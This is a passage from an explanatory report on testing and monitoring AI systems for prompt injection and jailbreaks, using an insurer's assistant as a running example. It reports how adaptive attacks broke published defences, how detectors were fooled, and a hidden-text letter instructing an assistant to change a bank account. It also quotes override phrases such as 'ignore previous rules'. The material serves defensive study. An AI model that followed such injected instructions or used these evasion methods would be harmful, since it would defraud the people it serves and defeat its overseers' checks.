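CAISI's five tasks also differed in how much harm they would do. One sent an innocuous email to a stranger, while another downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could allow many further attacks. The malicious program task had a high success rate, but the average of 57% does not show this. The insurer should report the success rate separately for each kind of harm, such as disclosing a claim or changing a bank account.

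If none of 300 independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate, and for a rate of 1% and 300 attempts this is 4.9%. At that rate, if fraudsters upload 50 hostile letters a day, one would succeed every two days on average.

The upper limit on the true success rate is higher when attempts resemble one another. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards in 110 browser scenarios, making ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the true rate would be below 0.3%. If the ten attempts in each scenario were so alike that they count as one, the rate could be as high as 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Testers had developed these against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so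 the result is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would withstand attacks designed for it and its safeguards.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see a model's parameters and internal computations, those who can see its output probabilities, and those who can see only its replies. An attacker may also know which defence is in place. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. MELON, one of the defences tested in the paper, runs the model once with the user's request and once with an unrelated request to summarise the retrieved data. If both runs call the same tool, the instruction probably came from the data. An automated search defeated MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

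Attackers can also adapt to a system's replies. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads each reply and changes its approach. Its first-turn success rate was 0% to 1%, so a single-turn test would have made the defending models look almost invulnerable. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo found a jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 of 4.3% at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

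An attack's measured success rate depends on what the grader counts as success. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, a successful attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing it. Software checked the action, and an LLM judge scored the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge, for a success rate of 8.5%. A test that ignored concealment would have reported nearly twice that rate. Automatic graders can be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

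A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing legitimate requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore reports both that the company's open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and that it complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The insurer should likewise measure how many genuine customer letters its defences block.

### Suites, searches, red teams and bounties

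A fixed suite is a stored collection of attacks that testers can rerun on each version of a system. It is inexpensive to run, but it can make comparisons between models unfair. Models that people attacked while building the collection tend to do worse on it, because the attacks exploit their weaknesses. Anthropic therefore uses Gray Swan's benchmark to compare only models that were not targets in the competitions that supplied its attacks.

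In an automated search, a program (often another language model) proposes attacks, scores the system's responses, and keeps the most promising attempts and varies them. It can make thousands of attempts, and its owner can rerun it later with the same settings.

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares one search with the combined efforts of many people, so it does not show that a typical red teamer would beat the search.

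A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid attack they report. It can attract people with unusual skills whom the company would not have thought to hire, but a lack of reports may mean only that the reward was too small. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing before the launch of Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. A company should therefore publish its definition of success before a bounty begins.

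| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Whether known attacks still work, and which version resists them better | Resistance to new attacks |
| Automated search | The success rate of a specified attacker with a specified number of attempts | Resistance to a better search or to inventive people |
| Human red team | That a weakness exists, even one that no program has looked for | A rate that another team would reproduce |
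| Bug bounty | That outsiders can break the system under the bounty's rules | A success rate, unless the company also counts failed attempts |

The insurer could run a fixed suite of attacks after every update and an automated search for new ones at regular intervals, and hire a red team before giving the assistant a powerful new tool. It should add each successful attack to the fixed suite, so that it notices if a later change undoes the repair.

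### Published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each, they selected the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes.

| Type of defence | Defences | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
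| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | At least 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76% to 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as hostile if the model fails. The attack evaded this check in every case and made the target model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

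Attack success rates were often much higher in the new tests than in the old ones. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. With this defense, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The successful attacks presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's own task, so repeating the task did not help. For MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate on the same framework was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%.

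These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks. The attackers also had generous computing budgets, and some received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker could break these defences, but it doesn't measure the resources a typical attack would need. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

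Anthropic raises a related objection to its own strictest tests. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This objection is weaker for a public assistant like the insurer's, because anyone can buy a policy, open an account and experiment with harmless requests before attempting fraud.

### Results for current models

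Every model in the 2026 competition was successfully attacked at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate as attempts continued. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not uniformly more resistant. Because participants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

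The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. If the insurer develops its test attacks on a weak model to save money, it may therefore greatly overestimate how well a stronger model resists attack.

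The newer models in Anthropic's September system card resist stored attacks better than the older ones. Gray Swan tested them with 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they had worked on many models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

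The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is inexact because the companies' models may have run with different safeguards.

Adaptive attacks produced much higher success rates. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from earlier attempts on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran both versions against the same models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before they answer.

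| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but less robust against the stronger one. Changing the attacker can therefore change how models rank, as well as their attack success rates. The safeguards, which inspect incoming data for injected instructions, greatly reduced most of the rates, but at least one attack still succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Because Shade trains on the test scenarios, these figures apply to an attacker who can practise on the exact task, and most real attacks should succeed less often.

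Many of the successful attacks on the Fable 5.1 system defeated a different model. When a safety classifier flags a request as possibly about hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, including every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself succeeded. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the others, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. But a deployer that tested Fable 5.1 without the routing would have missed every successful attack in this test.

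A model can also become more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also reports that, as an agent without the usual production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The insurer therefore needs a separate result for each kind of attack that matters to it.

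### Mathematical guarantees

Empirical tests can't prove that a system is robust, because there is always another attack to try. For small changes to images, mathematics can sometimes rule out every attack within a stated limit. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an image, asks the model to classify thousands of noisy copies, and takes the majority verdict. If a share p of the copies receives that verdict, no change smaller than

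R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a large majority can't disappear. In practice one uses a cautious estimate of p, since it comes from a finite number of copies.

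If the insurer's photo model rates a car as having minor damage in 99% of noisy copies, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ set to 0.25, then R is 0.58. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. Changing each by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale gives a change of size 1.5, which is outside the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a fraudster who sends a photograph of a different car.

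Language has no comparable measure of a small change. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a policy clause, while two letters that share almost no words can contain the same malicious instruction. Testers can sometimes prove that a text classifier's output will stay the same when words are replaced by synonyms from a fixed list, but the proof doesn't cover a new letter written by an attacker. A proof also needs an exact definition of a wrong output, which is easy to give for a damage rating but very hard for an open-ended reply.

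Guarantees about what the system can do are more practical. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit an agent's powers and keep untrusted text from deciding which actions it takes. If the insurer's payment software works correctly and sends money only to the bank account already on file, and the assistant cannot change that account, no letter can make the assistant redirect a payment. These limits do not stop the assistant from giving false information about the customer's cover.

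### When to test again

Rao and colleagues list the best frequency of monitoring among the field's open questions. A fixed interval alone is a poor guide, because systems and attacks change at irregular times. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its successor on 9 November. A deployer that tested once a year could have missed Fable 5.1 entirely. The insurer should repeat its attack tests when:

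- the model, its standing instructions, its safeguards or the routing between models changes
- the assistant gains a tool, a permission or a new source of documents
- someone publishes an attack that works on similar systems, or a stronger automated attacker becomes available
- an attack succeeds against the assistant, or the filters on live traffic show an unfamiliar pattern
- a set period, such as three months, has passed without any of these events.

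The scope of a repeat test should depend on what prompted it. If the system gains permission to read email attachments, it should be tested with new attacks hidden in attachments. A reworded instruction may need only the fixed test suite and a short automated search for attacks. If a new public attack works, the insurer may have to withdraw a tool until it has a fix.

When the attack success rate rises, the insurer needs to know whether its system has weakened or the attacks have improved. Suppose the rate was 2% in March and 8% in September, and both the system and the attacks changed in between. The staff can run the March attacks on the September system. If the attacks still succeed 2% of the time, stronger attacks probably explain the rise, but if they now succeed 8% of the time, the system has become weaker. If the insurer has kept the March system and its settings, the staff can also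 run the September attacks on it as a second check.

Small changes take many attempts to confirm. The insurer would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. An automated search can make that many, but a small red team probably can't. Human testers are more useful looking for new weaknesses than measuring small differences between versions.

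## Detecting attacks while a system is in use

Attack tests show the insurer which attacks could succeed, but not whether anyone is attempting them. To find out, the insurer has to look for attacks in its live traffic, where they are rare and usually disguised.

### What a monitor can observe

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches kinds of attack to the records that could reveal them. In a customer's message, a monitor can look for phrases such as "ignore previous rules" or count invisible characters, which attackers insert to break up words that a filter would recognise. For each retrieved document, it can record the source and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. A document that appears repeatedly in answers to unrelated questions is also suspicious, because someone may have written it to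 match many different searches. A tool that looks up a claim should return data, so a command in its output is a strong warning sign. The paper argues for these checks but does not measure how many attacks they would catch.

Tool calls are especially informative because a hijacked agent has to use its tools to do most kinds of harm. If a customer asks about a claim and the assistant tries to change a bank account, the mismatch is visible whatever wording the attacker used.

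Some misuse can be detected only by comparing activity across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) explains that an attacker can split a harmful task among several accounts so that no single conversation looks harmful. At the insurer, an odd sentence in one uploaded letter may mean nothing, but it deserves investigation if it appears in letters from nine new customers. To find patterns like this, Anthropic combines classifiers with automatic summaries of large numbers of conversations.

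A monitor also has to receive all the relevant traffic. In an October 2026 review, METR, which evaluates AI models, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### One request through the system

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's AI assistant about the progress of a storm claim and attaches a builder's letter. The letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to change the account into which the insurer pays claims.

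1. An input classifier, a model trained to recognise attacks, reads the message and the text of the letter and gives them a score of 0.6. The system refuses anything above 0.9 and sends staff an alert for anything above 0.5, so this request goes ahead with an alert.
2. The assistant retrieves the policy and tries to call the tool that changes bank details. The insurer's software holds the call because the customer did not ask for it.
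3. An output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, and can stop it midway.
4. The log records the message, the letter, the retrieved passages, the attempted tool call and both classifiers' scores.
5. A member of staff opens the alert, finds the hidden text and confirms the attack.
6. The insurer cancels the change, pauses payment on the claim, searches the log for similar letters and adds this one to its fixed suite of test attacks.

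The staff still have to find out who wrote the hidden text, because the customer may be the intended victim. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar sequence for misuse of Claude. Investigators work out what happened and, where the evidence allows, who was responsible. They then ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's defences.

The first step uses separate thresholds for refusing a request and for alerting staff because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Refusing a request stops an attack immediately, but a false refusal leaves a genuine customer without an answer. A false alert only takes up staff time, so the insurer can tolerate many more of these.

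### When attacks are rare

Suppose 20 of the insurer's 20,000 daily requests are attacks. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 18 of them but also flags 200 of the 19,980 harmless requests. Staff receive 218 alerts, and about one in twelve is a real attack. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 18 hours a day.

The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

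precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

For the insurer, this gives 8.3%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase it only to 9.1%, but raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 47%, because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

Published tests rarely show this problem, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' tool calls. In those with mixed test sets, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. One detector that the researchers trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.88, but it would raise 12 false alerts for every real one if 2% of sessions were attacks. At the insurer's attack rate of 0.1%, only one alert in 250 would be real.

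A second, more accurate classifier can check what the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to 2001 work on object detection, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most images that did not contain the object. The table shows what a second stage could do for the insurer, assuming it catches 95% of the attacks that reach it.

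| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Second stage added, wrongly flagging 1% of what it sees | 17 | 2 | 90% |
| Looser first stage (98% sensitivity, 95% specificity), same second stage | 19 | 10 | 65% |
| Looser first stage, second stage wrongly flagging 10% | 19 | 100 | 16% |

The second stage removes most of the false alerts but can't catch an attack that the first stage missed. The first stage should therefore flag more requests than it would if used alone, which in this example means sending about 1,000 a day to the second stage.

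The last row is probably closer to what an ordinary second stage would achieve, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones that most resemble attacks. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that prompt injection detectors wrongly flag security documents and policy text, often with near certainty. Some of the insurer's ordinary documents would also raise the false alarm rate, because they contain text that looks much like an attack, such as a clause telling the reader to disregard all earlier versions of a policy.

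False alarm rates measured on curated test prompts can also be far lower than the rates in real use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which language model's internal signals it used. At 20%, the insurer would get about 4,000 false alerts a day.

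The insurer should therefore set the threshold using its own traffic. To flag 1% of harmless requests, it can score 10,000 recent requests that contain no known attacks and place the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. This controls false alarms, but the classifier may then catch few attacks of some kinds. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real prompts, some detectors missed most attacks of particular kinds despite a high AUROC. The insurer also has to set the threshold again when the assistant gains new tools. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' tests, replacing every tool name with one unfamiliar to the detector raised its false alarm rate from 19% to 66%.

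### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually full results for classifiers that stop a widely used system from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone purify a restricted chemical. A language model wrote requests and replies to illustrate each rule, and the researchers varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. They used these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop a reply before it is finished.

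The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One apparent success exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

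The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing cost by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this result as a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. It also reports that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak, presumably in a later round of testing than the 2025 paper covers.

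In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for the request and the reply. For example, attackers could have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. The researchers therefore trained an "exchange classifier" to read the reply together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more computation, so they put a classifier that needed less computation in front of it.

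In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's hidden states, which takes almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a small Claude model, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The combination works well partly because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Requests refused |
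|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtains answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

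The final system is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model, according to Anthropic. It is less clear how much the new design reduced refusals. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Much of the fall therefore probably came from other changes, such as different thresholds.

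The evidence for greater robustness is also limited. If the first and last systems in the table were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

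These classifiers would not protect the insurer from fraud, because they look for information about weapons. The insurer also can't attach a probe to a model it rents. It could still copy the two-stage design, using a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check what the first flags.

### Attacks found in real use

Hidden instructions for AI systems exist on the web but are uncommon. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 cases on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Some were meant to keep AI crawlers away from the site's content, and others to improve someone's reputation or influence hiring and customer-support systems. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most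 8% of the time. Rates were highest for smaller models that received the page as plain text, without the markup that shows where each passage belongs.

In April 2026 Google described a similar search of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Most passages that matched phrases typical of prompt injection were harmless, and many came from articles about the attack. Google therefore used a language model to judge the intent of each match and had people check the results. The few attempts to steal data that it found were unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. However, the archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss new ones.

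Attackers have also begun to target automated decisions like those an insurer might make. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the first case it has seen of hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

AI developers see a different kind of attack, in which people use the model to harm others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and break-ins. In one case, criminals stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The insurer should therefore check that requests made with its key come from its own system. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents test its malicious software against security products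 and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. A detector that relies on fixed patterns may not stay useful for long against such attackers.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, not typical, so they don't show how common each kind of attack is. The same caution applies to trends. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify.

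One company's records may show only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. Guru and colleagues found that only 6.5% of the accounts they studied used Claude to move through a victim's network. Some of the others may have used another model for that step.

### Why a count of detected attacks does not measure robustness

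The number of attacks a monitor detects depends on the number of attempts and the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose the insurer's daily count of confirmed attacks falls from 18 to 9. Attackers may be making half as many attempts, or they may still be making 20 a day with new wording that cuts the classifier's sensitivity to 45%. In the second case, the report to management looks better although undetected attacks have risen from 2 a day to 11.

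*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that detectors miss mainly weak attacks. The success rate was 39% to 44% for attacks that two production detectors missed, and 37% to 46% for attacks they caught. The two detectors missed 53% to 68% of successful attacks.

Checking a random sample of unflagged requests would reveal little, because missed attacks are so rare. With 2 attacks among 19,782 unflagged requests, staff who read 500 requests a day would find about one attack every 20 days. A better method is to plant known attacks in the traffic, with the system's tools disconnected so that the attacks can do no damage. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 planted attacks, its sensitivity to attacks of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%.

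Planted attacks can't show how the classifier would handle a new method, and attackers control much of the text it reads. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had learned to associate long tool outputs with harmless sessions. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected text cut the detector's sensitivity from 77% to 3%, although the researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still hijack the agent. The insurer still has to measure the attack success rate in deliberate tests to estimate how well its system resists attack.

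### Privacy limits and vulnerability reports

Investigators need detailed logs, but these contain customers' private information. Timestamps and a record of what a customer did can still identify that person after names are removed. Summaries protect customers better but may omit the sentence that would have exposed an attack. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have no settled way to balance these needs.

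The insurer could keep flagged requests in full for a year. For other requests, it could delete the text after 30 days but keep the classifier scores, document hashes and tool calls. If it learned three months later of an attack that the classifier had missed, it could still find out which bank accounts had changed, but not what the hidden text said. Privacy law and promises to business customers can also prevent companies from sharing logs, so an AI developer that sees the same attack on several customers may be unable to show the insurer its evidence.

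Outsiders who discover a weakness often don't know where to report it. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain letter makes the assistant reveal another customer's claim. The cause could be the insurer's permissions, the provider's software or the AI developer's model. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners are unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to conventional security flaws. No central body receives such reports, and each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria.

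Apart from any legal duty to report incidents, the insurer can publish a contact address for reporting weaknesses and rules for permitted testing. It should agree in advance with its provider and the AI developer on how to share reports, because a weakness in the model may affect their other customers. It has to keep the reports confidential until it has a fix. Anthropic describes an attacker who appeared to study bug bounty submissions when planning break-ins, and who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while also extorting them. The insurer should then test the fix against reworded versions of the attack as well as the original, because a change that blocks one letter may not block another.

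## What general AI standards and laws require

General AI laws and standards increasingly require companies to monitor their systems after release. They seldom specify which measurements to use, what results are acceptable or how often to repeat the checks, so companies make most of those choices themselves.

### Kinds of document

A standard is a set of requirements or methods that expert committees have agreed on. Unlike a law, it is usually voluntary, although customers can require companies to follow it by contract. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish international AI standards. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in 2021.

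| Kind of document | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The EU AI Act | Binding, with fines for breaches |
| Harmonised standard | EN 18286, on quality management | Voluntary, but following it creates a legal presumption of conformity with the rules it covers |
| Voluntary standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | No legal effect of its own, though auditors can certify a company against it |
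| Technical specification | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring classifiers | Similar to a voluntary standard, for subjects where methods are still changing |
| Guidance | NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring | Information or advice |

The European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, an authority that suspects a breach must show that the system does not comply. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

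### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes what practitioners find missing. CAISI, part of NIST, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. They drew 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a wider consortium, or 216 in all, although the report gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring.

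| Category | Question | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of wrong answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Slow or misrouted requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether customers notice a doubtful answer |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Hidden instructions in uploaded letters |
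| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether the insurer keeps its logs for long enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrong answers discourage valid claims |

The categories overlap. Workshop participants talked more about human factors, while the papers covered security more. Both covered operational and compliance monitoring less.

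Practitioners seemed more concerned with how to measure functionality than with what to measure. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a repair. They also lacked good ground truth. The insurer needed ground truth to measure its error rate, and a baseline to tell whether a rate of 5% was a decline in performance.

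Participants also lacked methods they could trust. One complained of having no standards for judging monitoring, and another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Some did not know what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Existing standards are not always consistent either. One paper in the review found that "AI system" has one meaning in the ISO standards it assessed and another in the EU AI Act.

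Several of the obstacles would remain even with better methods. Metrics that suit one use may not suit another, which makes common tools hard to build. Monitoring costs money, and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. Models also change quickly, and according to one paper in the review, a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

NIST AI 800-4 is evidence of what practitioners think, but it doesn't survey what companies do. The organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, worked from notes instead of recordings, and ended their search for papers in June 2025. The number of comments on a problem doesn't show how serious it is. Rao and colleagues document these gaps without recommending a metric or a threshold, so the report contains no requirements to comply with.

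### Duties for high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not systems that answer questions about household policies. The provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, but the Act does not require anyone to measure how many of the assistant's answers are wrong.

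If the insurer also used a system from the same provider to price life insurance, that system would be high-risk, and four articles of the Act would govern its monitoring.

Article 15 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical thresholds. The system must perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The provider's instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, the system's defences must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidential information.

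Under Article 26, the insurer, as deployer, must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An insurer or bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. For other deployers, how well they monitor depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If these only recommend watching for unusual results, the deployer may have little idea what to measure.

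Article 72 makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring, the collection and analysis of data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. According to the *Article 72* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The data may come from deployers, so the provider and the insurer need to agree on what the insurer will share. Without the insurer's data, the provider may not know how often the model misprices a policy.

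Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines depend on the harm.

| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

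The reporting period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may take months to notice a problem and still report it on time. Many failures also fall outside the definition of a serious incident. If the pricing system gradually became less accurate and overcharged every customer by 3%, the total loss could be large, but the failure would probably not count unless the errors were discriminatory.

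### The later dates

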